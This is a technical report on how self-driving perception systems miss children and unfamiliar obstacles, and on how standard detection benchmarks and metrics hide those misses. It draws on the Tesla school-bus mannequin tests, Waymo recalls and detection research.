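Jalopnik's *Tesla Running So-Called 'Full Self-Driving' Software Splatters 'Child' In School Bus Test* bears on the second objection, since it states that the car detected the figure and classified it as a pedestrian but didn't slow down. The article seems to describe a single earlier run with the same software version, and the group didn't mention a pedestrian on the screen in its own announcement of the eight Austin runs, so this detail may not apply to all of them.

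If the report is accurate, the system recognized the mannequin as a person in that run but failed to respond. The mannequin's appearance therefore matters much less, since the failure can't easily be excused on the grounds that it was only a dummy. A possible exception is an end-to-end system, where the figures on the screen may come from a different part of the software than the braking does, so the driver could see a pedestrian that had little influence on the brakes.

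As with the Cruise dummy, we don't know how far away the mannequin was when the software recognised it. Even if it was too late to avoid a collision, the car could still have braked to reduce the speed of impact, so if it did nothing, it failed to respond to a mannequin it had recognised.

Witnesses disagree about whether the car braked in Austin. The Austin Chronicle reports that it did not slow for the bus and paused only after hitting the mannequin, and Wilkins writes that it made no attempt to slow down. Dnistran writes that it braked from around 20 mph, but too late, and CleanTechnica (2025) agrees. The accounts may be compatible. Wilkins adds that the car took a full car's length to stop after the impact. A Model Y is about 4.8 metres long, and stopping from 20 mph in that distance takes braking of about 8.3 metres per second squared, close to the most that tyres can manage on a dry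 road. If the car was travelling at 20 mph, it must therefore have started braking at about the moment of impact or slightly before. If it was travelling at 25 mph, the speed given in Streetsblog USA's *Are Tesla's First Robotaxis Safe For U.S. Roads?* (2025), it must have started earlier.

The car's failure to stop for the bus was more serious than its failure to stop for the mannequin. Streetsblog USA puts the bus a few hundred yards away at the start, so the car had far longer to react to it, and a careful driver would have stopped there and never reached the mannequin. The critics may be right that a human couldn't have stopped in the final second. CleanTechnica describes the figure coming out from behind a parked car, and a child running at 10 km/h covers a one-metre gap in about 0.4 seconds.

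We don't know whether the software failed to recognise the flashing lights and the stop sign, had no rule for them, or recognised them and drove on. A pedestrian on the screen doesn't help to distinguish between these possibilities.

### What eight hits in eight runs can show

Let p be the chance that the car hits the mannequin on any one run of this test. If the runs are independent, the chance of eight hits in a row is p⁸. If p were 50%, eight hits would happen only about 0.4% of the time. The lowest value of p that would still produce them at least 5% of the time is

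p = 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.69

The one-sided 95% lower bound on how often the car fails to avoid the mannequin is about 69%, so the results are hard to reconcile with a car that avoids it more than about 31% of the time in this set-up. NewsNation's *Safety concerns emerge as Tesla robotaxis prepare for launch* counted six runs, not eight, which would lower the bound to 61%. For the three runs of June 2022, the bound is 37%.

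The runs were probably not independent, because they used the same car, software and street on the same morning. If an odd shadow at that spot confused the software once, it could do so all eight times. In the extreme case, the eight runs count as one observation, and the bound falls to 5%. The repetition does show that the collision was not a fluke at that spot, which is what the organisers wanted to establish.

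The 69% also applies only to this set-up, which the group chose after seeing the software fail in a similar one. That is a fair way to show that a fault exists and that Tesla hasn't fixed it, but the figure doesn't measure how often a Tesla would hit a child in ordinary driving, which depends on how often children run out and how often the driver steps in. A few runs without the bus would have shown whether the car reacts to the mannequin alone, and a few with a child-sized figure standing in full view would have shown whether timing was the problem. Testing human drivers who didn't know what to expect would have provided a comparison.

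The test resembles a real collision in March 2023, when a Tesla in North Carolina hit Tillman Mitchell, a teenager getting off a school bus, and broke his neck and leg. The Dawn Project calls the car "self-driving", but Jalopnik reports only that investigators suspected Tesla's driver-assistance software may have been on. The crash shows that the scenario is realistic, but it doesn't confirm that the software would respond to a child as it did to the mannequin.

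Tesla's general position is that a driver must be ready to take over, and Engadget's *Tesla blows past stopped school bus and hits kid-sized dummies* quotes its requirement for "a fully attentive driver". On this view, a test in which the driver deliberately does nothing leaves out part of the system. This argument is reasonable only if drivers pay attention. The Los Angeles Times (2023) describes another Dawn Project video in which a giant teddy bear sat in the driver's seat and the car gave no warning before it hit a child-sized mannequin. The argument also doesn't apply to a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, and Dnistran reports Elon Musk as saying that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin would use the same software as its other new cars.

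Tesla's *Article 39*, a later summary of its evidence for FSD in Europe, reports more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six cities, with no safety-critical events. If the figures are accurate and the tests were independent, the rate of such events is below about one in 77,000 tests, with 95% confidence. But each test was an encounter with a fixed part of the road, such as a traffic light, roundabout or crosswalk. Unless many of them included a child running out from behind a vehicle, they are weak evidence about what happened in Austin. Eight successful stops in Austin wouldn't have shown that the car stops reliably either, because it could still have been hitting the mannequin up to 31% of the time.

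## Objects that belong to no trained class

A car's detector may draw no box around a mattress in the road, even in daylight with nothing in the way, because a mattress, unlike a mannequin, doesn't resemble any class the detector has learned. Researchers call such an object out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the objects in the training data. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, gives debris, animals and unfamiliar types of vehicle as examples.

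The camera records the mattress as clearly as anything else. The trouble starts in training, with the objects that annotators left unlabelled.

### A mattress in training and on the road

Suppose a training image shows two parked cars, a pedestrian and an old mattress leaning against a wall. The annotators' class list doesn't include mattresses, so they draw boxes around only the cars and the pedestrian. Early in training, the detector produces a candidate box around the mattress because it has clear edges and stands out from the wall. This box overlaps none of the labelled ones, so standard training classes it as background, as Zohar, Wang and Yeung (2022) explain in *PROB*.

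Training lowers the detector's scores for unlabelled mattresses, sofas, ladders and loose tyres in the training images, just as it lowers the score of a mannequin labelled "background", so the detector learns to give low scores to similar objects. Both stages of a two-stage detector learn this, because the stage that proposes regions trains on the same labels. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2022) points out that if this stage never proposes an unknown object, no later step can identify it.

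Training treats unlabelled objects as background, which *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) calls the core of the problem. This can also affect trained classes. *Extending One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals* (2022) gives the example of a group of people in which annotators label only a few, so training treats the others as background.

Suppose a mattress has fallen off a van and lies 40 metres ahead of a car. The detector scores the candidate box around it 0.06 for "truck", 0.04 for "car" and 0.01 for "person", then discards the box because these scores are below the confidence threshold. The planning software therefore receives no record of the mattress. At 50 km/h, the car reaches it in just under three seconds. A child's score usually rises as the car gets closer, but a mattress doesn't look more like a truck at 10 metres than at 40.

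A score threshold low enough to keep an object from no trained class, such as a mattress, would also keep many boxes that contain only background. *Beyond Known Objects* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2026) tested a standard detector on 890 everyday photographs in which annotators had labelled 1,853 objects outside its 80 classes. The paper took the highest class score in each box and measured how far the scores for known and unknown objects lay from those for background, with 0 meaning identical. The distance was 0.530 for known objects and 0.126 for unknown ones.

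*Detecting What Matters* (2025) describes a second possible outcome, in which the detector confidently assigns the object to a class it knows. A mattress labelled "truck" is safer than one with no label, because the car will probably brake. But the software may predict that the "truck" will keep driving, as Uber's software in Tempe predicted that a "bicycle" would follow its lane.

### Odd poses, new variants and new classes

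Some unfamiliar objects still belong to a trained class. A truck lying on its side is a known object in an odd pose. A cargo bike with a large box in front is a new variant of a known class if the training images showed only ordinary bicycles. Missing either is a recognition failure, because the detector's makers meant it to find trucks and bicycles. A mattress belongs to no trained class, so missing it is a specification failure.

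*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) found that detectors locate unknown objects more easily when they resemble known classes, but also mistake them for those classes more often. A detector might therefore call the cargo bike a motorcycle and output nothing for the mattress, which looks very different from any known class.

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) was the first large collection of such objects from real driving. (This is Kaican Li, not the Li who compared miss rates for children and adults.) The group selected 1,500 scenes from three driving datasets and labelled 5,937 objects in 34 classes. Each object had to be unusual and either block the car's path or be about to. More than 90% came from classes outside the usual lists, such as dogs and strollers, and the rest were unusual members of common classes.

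They measured average recall, the share of objects found, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The results for some of the detectors were:

| Detector and training data | Ordinary test images | CODA, common classes only | CODA, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, BDD100K | 40.4% | 27.5% | 12.8% |
| RetinaNet, SODA10M | 50.7% | 28.7% | 11.9% |
| Cascade R-CNN, SODA10M | 51.6% | 27.2% | 8.3% |
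| Deformable DETR, SODA10M | 49.4% | 34.6% | 7.2% |
| ORE, SODA10M | 59.7% | 18.5% | 8.3% |

The 12.8% was the best result of any detector. ORE was designed to mark objects outside its class list as "unknown", but its recall on the new classes was only 3.4%. Detectors also had trouble with unusual members of classes they had learned, as the middle column shows.

Average recall is a strict measure, so these figures don't mean that a car misses seven out of eight strange objects. At the usual IoU of 0.5, the best result was 25.2%. The selection of objects also made the test harder. For 1,057 of the scenes, software proposed the candidates and discarded objects that an existing detector had already recognised. On the other hand, the scoring for all objects ignored class, so a traffic cone labelled "pedestrian" counted as found.

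Traffic cones, barriers and similar objects made up most of the collection, so a few extra classes would cover much of it. Detectors trained on BDD100K, which had the longest class list, did best on the new classes. But Kaican Li and colleagues argue that no list can cover everything that might appear on a road, so researchers have looked for methods that don't need a class for the object.

### Scoring what looks unfamiliar

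An anomaly score measures how poorly a part of the image fits everything the system knows. De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, adapted one such method, PixOOD, for small onboard computers. It cuts the image into patches of 14 or 16 pixels a side and compares each with 19 classes from street images, including road and sky as well as cars and people. For each class c, it estimates F_c, the share of that class's training patches that fit the class no better than the new patch does. The anomaly score is

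score = 1 − (the highest F_c of any class)

A patch of asphalt might fit "road" at least as well as 60% of the road patches in training, which gives it a score of 0.4. If a patch of mattress fits no class better than 3% of that class's training patches do, the method gives it a score of 0.97 without needing any pictures of mattresses.

The method's typical error is to flag things that are unfamiliar but harmless. De Martino and colleagues tested it on LostAndFound, a dataset of street images with small obstacles on the road. They set the threshold so that the method flagged 95% of the obstacle pixels. At that threshold, it also flagged 1.81% of the normal pixels within the road and pavement, where such tests are usually scored, and 70.49% of the normal pixels over the whole image.

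A car could search only the road for anomalies, but it would have to find the road in the same images. Even 1.81% of the road's pixels is a lot, about 12,000 if the road fills a third of a two-million-pixel image. Those pixels might form one patch in a corner or dozens of phantom obstacles.

### Finding objects and filled space without names

A class-agnostic detector gives each box it draws a single "objectness" score, the likelihood that the box encloses an object of any kind. But it usually learns from the same labels as an ordinary detector, in which objects outside the trained classes, such as a mattress, count as background. The region-proposing stage of a two-stage detector is class-agnostic, and its average recall on the CODA dataset was at most 10.6%.

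Researchers have tried to correct this in training. The method in *Extending One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals* leaves out background areas that look like objects. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* describes pasting labelled objects onto a background made from a small region of the image, because a small region is unlikely to contain an unlabelled object. In *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background*, Singh, Jones and colleagues (2025) look for regions that carry little information and train the detector to detect no objects there.

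Zhang, Lu and Betz leave the detector as it is and use the numbers in its last hidden layer. For each box they calculate

NAN = sum of the absolute values ÷ number of active units

NAN (negative-aware norm) tends to be higher for unknown objects than for background, but on its own it was also high for tiny fragments and for boxes along the edge of the image. False boxes around fragments are the typical error of class-agnostic methods. On a road, they might enclose a patch of tar or the edge of a shadow. A small classifier, trained in minutes, combines NAN with the class score and the size and position of the box, which raised the distance between unknown objects and background from 0.126 to 0.538.

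An occupancy map divides the space around the car into small cubes and predicts which ones are filled, without needing to separate objects. A mattress in the lane becomes a group of filled cubes, and the car can avoid it without classifying it. *ReinSeg* (2026) cites ProOOD, a method from the same year that combines such maps with out-of-distribution detection.

Occupancy maps are weakest at detecting low, thin objects. If the cubes are 40 centimetres high, a mattress 25 centimetres thick fills only part of the bottom layer, and a small error in the estimated height of the road could hide it. The software that Kaican Li and colleagues used to propose objects for CODA has a similar problem. It groups 3D points measured by lidar, and on one part of the dataset it found 44.9% of the large objects at an IoU of 0.5, compared with 8.3% for Faster R-CNN. But it first removes all points at ground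 level, partly to avoid clutter such as tin cans and small branches, so it may also remove flat objects that matter.

### Asking for objects in words

An open-vocabulary detector takes its class list as text. It learns from large collections of images and descriptions to match regions of a picture with words, so an engineer can add "mattress" to the list without retraining the detector. But the engineer still has to think of mattresses, so an object missing from the training labels may be missing from the text list too. A general word such as "object" avoids this problem if the detector responds to it.

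Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, tested several general phrases on 179 images from LostAndFound, each with one labelled obstacle. They used a low confidence threshold of 0.1:

| Detector | Text | Obstacles found | False boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | "object" | 86% | 10.5 |
| Grounding DINO | "obstacle on the street" | 66% | 8.7 |
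| OmDet | "object" | 85% | 2.1 |
| OmDet | "something on the street" | 22% | 1.2 |
| YOLO-World | "object on the street" | 74% | 1.1 |
| YOLO-World | "obstacle on the street" | 5% | 0.01 |
| Faster R-CNN | none (fixed class list) | 21% | 3.8 |

With the right phrase, all three open-vocabulary detectors found far more obstacles than Faster R-CNN. But changing "object" to "obstacle" in the phrase cut the share of obstacles YOLO-World found from 74% to 5%, although the two words mean nearly the same thing on a road. This sensitivity to wording is the characteristic error of open-vocabulary detectors. They also produce many false boxes, though some probably enclose real objects, such as parked cars, that had no label in this test. In *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection* (2024), Grounding DINO and OmDet mistook paintings on the road for objects.

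The obstacles were also fairly large, covering at least 3,000 pixels each. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a mattress lying lengthways (2 metres long, 1.4 metres wide and 25 centimetres thick) reaches that size only within about 14 metres, too close for a car at 50 km/h to stop. With a longer focal length, the mattress would reach that size from farther away.

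Mütze and colleagues then used an image generator to put thousands of strange objects into the same scenes. Whether a detector missed an object depended more on the object's location than on its type. In some scenes the detectors missed almost every object, so adding another trained class would not have helped much there.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Recall on CODA has roughly tripled. *Training-Free Open-Ended Object Detection and Segmentation via Attention as Prompts* (2024) reports an average recall of 40.1% for VL-SAM, which combines a vision-language model with a model that outlines objects. VL-SAM generates its own object names, so it doesn't need a list of them. Its successor, *VL-SAM-V2* (2025), picked out sacks and cranes in CODA images.

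Results were much less favourable on a newer benchmark, *OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024), which labels 6,597 unusual objects in 2,000 driving scenes, including open manholes, tangled wires and motorcycles under rain covers. On classes absent from the nuScenes training data, VL-SAM's average recall was 5.41%. YOLO-World v2 had the best result, 10.16%, and every detector with a fixed class list scored 0.00%.

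The zeros partly result from the scoring. A detection counted only if its name closely matched the label, so a fixed-list detector that drew a perfect box around a cement block and called it a car got no credit, though the same box would have counted on CODA. The open-vocabulary models also predicted irrelevant things, such as the sky, and drew repeated boxes around parts of one object.

YOLO-World v2 would be a poor replacement for an ordinary detector. Its recall on known nuScenes classes was 18.68%, compared with 45.41% for the best fixed-list model. When Xia and colleagues merged the outputs of the two, recall was 46.65% on known classes and 10.06% on unknown ones. A carmaker could therefore add a detector for unknown objects and keep its existing one, if the car's computer can run both.

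The highest figures from 2025 and 2026 come from tests that are further from ordinary driving. *CODE* (2026) reports 86.0% recall on unknown objects, up from 65.1% for an earlier method, but on a benchmark of general images. It also warns that the benchmark's categories may already have appeared in the training data of large pre-trained models, in which case the objects were not really unknown. The best anomaly method ranked in *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) caught 95% of anomalous pixels while flagging 2.11% of normal ones, in a test of 60 images.

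SAM 3, a recent model that outlines everything matching a phrase, has similar limits. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) applied it to images from six cameras on a car and found its confidence lowest for small classes, including pedestrians and traffic cones. In *Taming SAM3 in the Wild*, Pei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that the match between words and images breaks down when the images differ from the model's training images.

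De Martino and colleagues ran PixOOD at up to 75 images a second on an onboard computer, well above their target of 25. But the fastest setting appears to use images 640 pixels wide, while the 1.81% result came from images 2,048 pixels wide. An object 20 pixels across in the larger image is about 6 pixels across in the smaller one, less than half the width of a patch.

False alarms remain the harder problem. With its best phrase, YOLO-World drew 1.1 false boxes per image, or about 40,000 an hour at ten images a second. A higher threshold and a tracker would remove most of them, but if one in a thousand survived, the car would still have 40 false alarms an hour. Even before such filtering, the detector missed a quarter of the obstacles. Newer models find many more unknown objects, but these results don't show that any of them can do so fast enough and with few enough false alarms for use in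 a car. Companies may have better unpublished systems. According to Zhang, Lu and Betz, deployed cars often rely on additional sensors and cautious fallbacks, such as an emergency stop, instead of modelling unknown objects explicitly.

### Detected but given too little importance

A car can also detect an obstacle and hit it anyway. On 21 May 2024, a Waymo robotaxi with no passengers was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, when it struck a wooden utility pole. Waymo recalled the software in 672 vehicles. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), lists four conditions that together could lead to such a collision:

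- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The perception system could only score the pole if it had detected something there, so this was a response failure. The filing doesn't explain how the score works, but the name suggests an estimate of the harm a collision would do. Suppose that software brakes only when

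p × C > B

where p is the probability that the object is there, C is the estimated cost of hitting it and B is the cost of braking. If C is 50 times B, the car brakes whenever p is above 2%. If the software wrongly sets C at half of B, the car never brakes, however certain the detection is. A better detector raises p, which doesn't help in this case. Waymo instead changed its software's response to poles and added hard road edges to its map.

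Researchers disagree about how much a system needs to know about an object to judge its importance. Kaican Li and colleagues argue that detecting an obstacle matters more than identifying it. Xia and colleagues reply, in effect, that a system needs an accurate description to tell whether an object is solid or might suddenly move. A car should detect both a plastic bag and a cement block but brake hard only for the block. The software doesn't need an object's exact name, though, and "heavy and fixed to the ground" would have been enough for the pole.

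Human reactions could be used to judge which objects matter. *COOOL* (2024) presents 200 dashcam videos of hazards, including kangaroos, plastic bags and smoke, with tags that describe how the driver responded. *2COOOL* (2025) describes a follow-up workshop on such hazards.

Waymo's next recall, in May 2025, is harder to classify. It covered 1,212 vehicles and followed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven collisions that the agency had cited and nine more that Waymo reported, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributes them either to how its software detected the barrier or to how it then responded, but does not say how many collisions were due to each.

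A car could plausibly hit a chain because its software failed to detect it, or because the software detected it but treated it as too slight to matter. A chain 2 centimetres thick is only one pixel high at 20 metres in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and most of any box around it is empty road. Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar, so the collisions don't show what the cameras alone detected. Waymo's records would probably settle which failure occurred in each collision, because they should show whether the system had registered an object before impact.

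In May 2026, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. The cars had detected the water, so the fault was in how they responded to it.

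## How standard benchmarks hide these failures

Benchmarks let researchers compare detectors by applying fixed scoring rules to a labelled test collection. Most have no labels for mattresses, so a detector that never finds one loses no points. Children and partly hidden adults usually are labelled, but a detector can miss many of them and still score well, partly because of simple arithmetic and partly because of the scoring rules.

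### One score for everyone

In the tests by Li and colleagues, Faster R-CNN missed 5.24% of 19,524 adults and 26.06% of 591 children. That is about 1,023 adults and 154 children, so the miss rate for everyone together is

(1,023 + 154) ÷ (19,524 + 591) = 5.85%

The detector was five times as likely to miss a child as an adult, but its combined miss rate was only 0.6 percentage points above its rate for adults. Children make up 2.9% of the people, so each percentage point of the gap between the child and adult rates adds 0.029 points to the combined rate. A detector that missed about 3% of the adults and every child would also have a combined miss rate of 5.85%.

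A score that pools adults and children can improve even when the detector misses more children. If engineers cut the miss rate for adults to 4.5% and the rate for children nearly doubled to 50%, the pooled score would improve slightly.

Scoring detectors separately on children requires age labels. The datasets that Li and colleagues used had none, so the researchers added them. The work was tedious but not especially difficult, and the two annotators agreed closely on who was a child, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.83 and 0.93 on each dataset. The public ranking on the EuroCity Dataset website still has no score for children, only for "reasonable", small, occluded and all pedestrians.

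### People who don't count

Most rankings use the "reasonable" subset, which leaves out many of the people who are hardest to detect. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* defines this subset as people whose labelled box is at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible.

Dollár, Wojek and colleagues report in *Pedestrian Detection* that the median box in the Caltech dataset was 48 pixels tall, so the 50-pixel height rule excludes more than half of the boxes. They calculated that, with their camera and a car at 55 km/h, an adult who is 80 pixels tall in the image is 1.5 seconds away, and one who is 30 pixels tall is 4 seconds away. They therefore considered it essential to detect people between 30 and 80 pixels tall, but the rule excludes those under 50. In two thermal-camera test sets that Arbez and colleagues examined, more than 35% of the labelled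 people were 29 pixels tall or less.

Detectors do much worse on people outside the "reasonable" subset. Averaged over a range of confidence thresholds, the pedestrian detector CSP missed 11.0% of people in the reasonable subset of CityPersons and 49.3% of those who were less than 65% visible. The top entry in the EuroCity ranking, from 2020, missed 4.2% of the reasonable subset, 9.5% of small pedestrians and 21.6% of occluded ones.

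The scoring program treats each person outside the subset as an ignore region. This prevents a correct box around that person from counting as a false positive, as it would if their label were deleted. But the program also doesn't count an error when the detector misses them.

The same rule applies to some people who are large and in full view:

- EuroCity Persons ignores anyone who is sitting, lying down or behind glass, so a detector could miss every person lying in the road without any effect on its score.
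- Caltech ignores anyone whose box the edge of the image cuts off, which includes a child who has just run in from the side.
- EuroCity Persons normally ignores "neighbouring" classes, such as moped riders in a test of bicycle riders. If riders count as neighbours of pedestrians, the pedestrian score also leaves out wheelchair users, whom the dataset labels as riders.

Feifel and colleagues give an example in which the reasonable subset leaves out a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. Most of the people the subset keeps are far away. When the researchers sorted the CityPersons validation images by their own rules, they found 1,269 clearly visible people in the background and only 348 close to the car.

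Ignore regions can also help reveal a gap. Brandão used them to score children separately by ignoring all the adults. The method works for any labelled group.

### One average for many thresholds

Because lowering the confidence threshold trades misses for false alarms, researchers compare detectors by looking at the miss rate together with the number of false positives per image (FPPI):

FPPI = false positives ÷ number of images

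Dollár and colleagues take the miss rate at nine FPPI values between 0.01 and 1, each about 1.8 times the one before. They combine the nine miss rates, m₁ to m₉, into a log-average miss rate (LAMR), which is their geometric mean:

LAMR = exp[(ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) ÷ 9]

Two detectors can have the same LAMR and behave very differently at any one threshold. Here are two invented ones:

| | Miss rate at 0.01 FPPI | at 0.1 FPPI | at 1 FPPI | LAMR |
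|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Detector B | 40% | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |

B's miss rate falls by the same factor at each of the eight steps. If a car can tolerate only one false positive per hundred images, B misses four times as many people as A. B also looks better under the geometric mean than under an ordinary average, which would be 14.5% for its nine miss rates.

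At ten images a second, 1 FPPI means 36,000 false positives an hour, so a carmaker probably cares more about the strict end of the range than the loose end, but LAMR gives both ends equal weight. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) makes the related criticism that the usual range doesn't reflect improvements in box placement well, because these matter most at the lowest FPPI values.

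Dollár and colleagues chose an average because it is more stable than the miss rate at any single point and, for the detectors they tested, was close to the miss rate at 0.1 FPPI. The average is useful for ranking research models, but a car's detector runs at one threshold, where its miss rate may differ from the average.

Feifel and colleagues tested how well LAMR predicts a detector's performance at a threshold suitable for driving. They trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four designs, and found the highest threshold at which each one missed as few nearby, clearly visible people as it could. The detector with the best LAMR on the reasonable subset, 8.8%, had to be set at 0.08, while one from the design with the worst average LAMR could be set at 0.24. At these thresholds, the number of "ghosts", boxes with no person near them, had no clear relation to LAMR. Even the lowest count was 0.48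 per image, and it came from the design with the worst average LAMR.

Thresholds also varied greatly between detectors of the same design that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training, so a carmaker can't copy a suitable threshold from a published paper.

Li and colleagues report plain miss rates, which avoids the averaging but leaves out false positives. They couldn't count false positives separately for each group, because an unmatched box might enclose a real person outside the reasonable subset. Faster R-CNN's low miss rates may therefore be partly due to a permissive threshold. This weakens comparisons between detectors more than comparisons between children and adults, because each detector used the same settings for both groups.

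### What 71 children can show

Even a benchmark that scores children separately may contain too few of them to measure miss rates reliably. Li and colleagues report that Faster R-CNN missed 25.00% of children by day, 33.80% at night and 26.06% overall. They don't say how many of the 591 children were in each group, but only one split fits these rates well, with 130 misses among 520 children by day and 24 among 71 at night.

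An approximate 95% interval for a miss rate p measured on n people is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

At night, the detector missed 24 of 71 children, or 33.8%, with a margin of error of 11.0 points (roughly 23% to 45%). It missed 7.34% of adults, far below that range, so we can be confident that it missed children more often than adults.

We can't be confident that the detector did worse on children at night than by day. The difference is 8.8 points, but its 95% interval runs from about −3 to +20. Results from the other seven detectors don't resolve this uncertainty, because Li and colleagues tested them on the same 71 children.

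The results for rain are based on even fewer children. All eight miss rates for children in the rain are multiples of 5%, which suggests that there were only 20 children. Li and colleagues found that three of the four specialised pedestrian detectors no longer had a statistically significant age gap in rain, and suggested that rain might marginally reduce the bias. But the gap for one of the three, PRNet, was slightly larger in rain (21.68 points) than in dry weather (20.39 points), and was no longer significant only because there were so few children.

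A result of "no significant difference" on a small group can therefore hide a gap of 20 points. A reader who sees only that result, without the number of children, may conclude that the detector detects children and adults equally well.

### One image or the whole approach

These scores treat each image separately. A car approaching a child records many images of her and can miss her in some of them, as long as it detects her in enough others to stop in time. Single-image miss rates may therefore overstate the danger, a limitation Brandão acknowledges in his study.

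If misses in different images were independent, they would overstate it enormously. The chance of missing a child in n images in a row would be

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of a miss in one image. In the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle near the start of this report, fourteen misses in a row led to a crash. With Faster R-CNN's miss rate for children, the chance of fourteen independent misses is 0.2606¹⁴, or about one in 150 million.

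Misses of the same child in successive images are correlated. She wears the same coat in every image, and her posture, the light and the parked car in front of her hardly change in a tenth of a second. Whatever caused the detector to miss her in one image is probably still there in the next.

Suppose that a fifth of children are hard to detect, and the detector misses them in 95% of images, while it misses the others in 8.75%. The average miss rate is still about 26%. But the chance of missing a child fourteen times in a row is now

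0.2 × 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 10%

because nearly half of the hard children go undetected throughout. These proportions are invented, but the same single-image score is compatible with one crash in 150 million approaches or one in ten.

Real detectors sometimes miss an object for a long time. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how the detector BEVFusion failed to match a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. At ten labelled frames a second, that is about 160 misses in a row. If misses were independent from frame to frame, a run this long would almost never happen, even with a detector that missed the vehicle half the time. The case shows only that long runs of misses happen, because the object was a vehicle, not a child, and a badly placed box would also have counted as a miss.

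The objection has two other weaknesses. First, the extra images help only if they come early enough. At 55 km/h, the adult in the example by Dollár and colleagues grows from 30 to 80 pixels in 2.5 seconds, and by then there may be too little time to warn a driver. Detecting a child in every image after that point would raise the detector's average without preventing a collision.

Many systems brake only after several detections in a row, and one miss restarts the count. A single-image score can therefore understate the danger. If a system needs three detections, and misses are independent, Faster R-CNN detects an adult in all three images 85% of the time and a child only 40% of the time.

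The standard test on the Caltech dataset takes one frame per second of video and scores each separately, so five misses could mean that the detector missed five people once each or one person five times. Researchers could distinguish these cases by reporting the share of pedestrians whom a detector finds before the car is within stopping distance of them. The dataset's labels already link each person's boxes from frame to frame. Its roughly 350,000 boxes belong to only about 2,300 pedestrians, each visible for about five seconds on average. Arbez and colleagues likewise note that a full evaluation of emergency braking has to consider movement and continuity over time.

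### Sorting errors by cause

Feifel and colleagues propose replacing the usual score with one that separates errors by cause. They use the labelled outline of each person, which is more precise than a box, to sort missed people into five groups: clearly visible and near, clearly visible and far, hidden by objects, hidden by other people, and hidden by both. They also sort false positives into boxes of the wrong size around a real person, badly placed boxes close to a real person, and "ghosts", which are detections where there is no person.

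Their filtered log-average miss rate is the LAMR for one of the five groups. A second version counts only ghosts as false positives, on the grounds that a second box around a real pedestrian is less disruptive than a box around nothing. The average results for the four designs were:

| Design | Reasonable subset, usual LAMR | Near and visible, filtered | Near and visible, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|---|
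| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

The last design is the worst by the usual score, but in the final column it is about level with the best. The second-best design by the usual score is the worst in that column. The choice of score affects which detectors people build, since teams often keep the version of a model that does best on the reasonable subset, as Feifel and colleagues did.

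The new ranking is less certain than it looks because only 348 people were near and clearly visible. The difference between 1.9% and 2.8% is therefore about three people. The paper's confidence intervals account for randomness in training but not for the small number of pedestrians.

The definition of "near" also puts children at a disadvantage. Feifel and colleagues calculated that a car at 30 km/h needs 22 metres to stop on a slippery road, including some added distance, and that a 1.7-metre adult is about 190 pixels tall at that distance. They count anyone at least that tall in the image as near. A 1-metre child reaches 190 pixels only at 13 metres. Between 13 and 22 metres, she is within the car's stopping distance, but the metric puts her in the background. The researchers expect depth information to improve the separation between near and background pedestrians, and it would also correct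 this error.

### Weighting errors by danger

Other metrics give more weight to a miss that could cause serious harm. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), which Volk and colleagues first presented in 2020, gives an example from a real street scene. The detector found five of nine road users and drew no false boxes, so its precision was 100% and its recall 56%. Its safety score was zero because one of the four it missed was a cyclist the car could have killed.

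Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, score each missed object by multiplying how critical it is to detect by how severe a collision would be. The worst miss in a scene counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one, and the second worst four times as much. They tested the metric on simulated accidents, using a statistical model of a sensor instead of a real detector. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.974 out of 1 and never fell below 0.8, while the safety score for objects averaged 0.697 and fell as low as 0.019.

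The severity formula has an awkward consequence for children. It estimates a pedestrian's risk of death or serious injury from the car's speed V and the pedestrian's age A:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(2.9893 − 0.0013V² − 0.0286A))

If V is in km/h, the risk at 40 km/h is 32% for a six-year-old and 75% for a 70-year-old. If the metric's conversion is linear throughout, these risks become severities of about 0.26 and 0.60, so missing the child counts less than half as much as missing the 70-year-old. Older people are more fragile, so the formula may well be accurate. But the metric gives the least weight to the group that detectors miss most often, and it treats any risk of serious injury below 50% as if it meant no real harm to the pedestrian.

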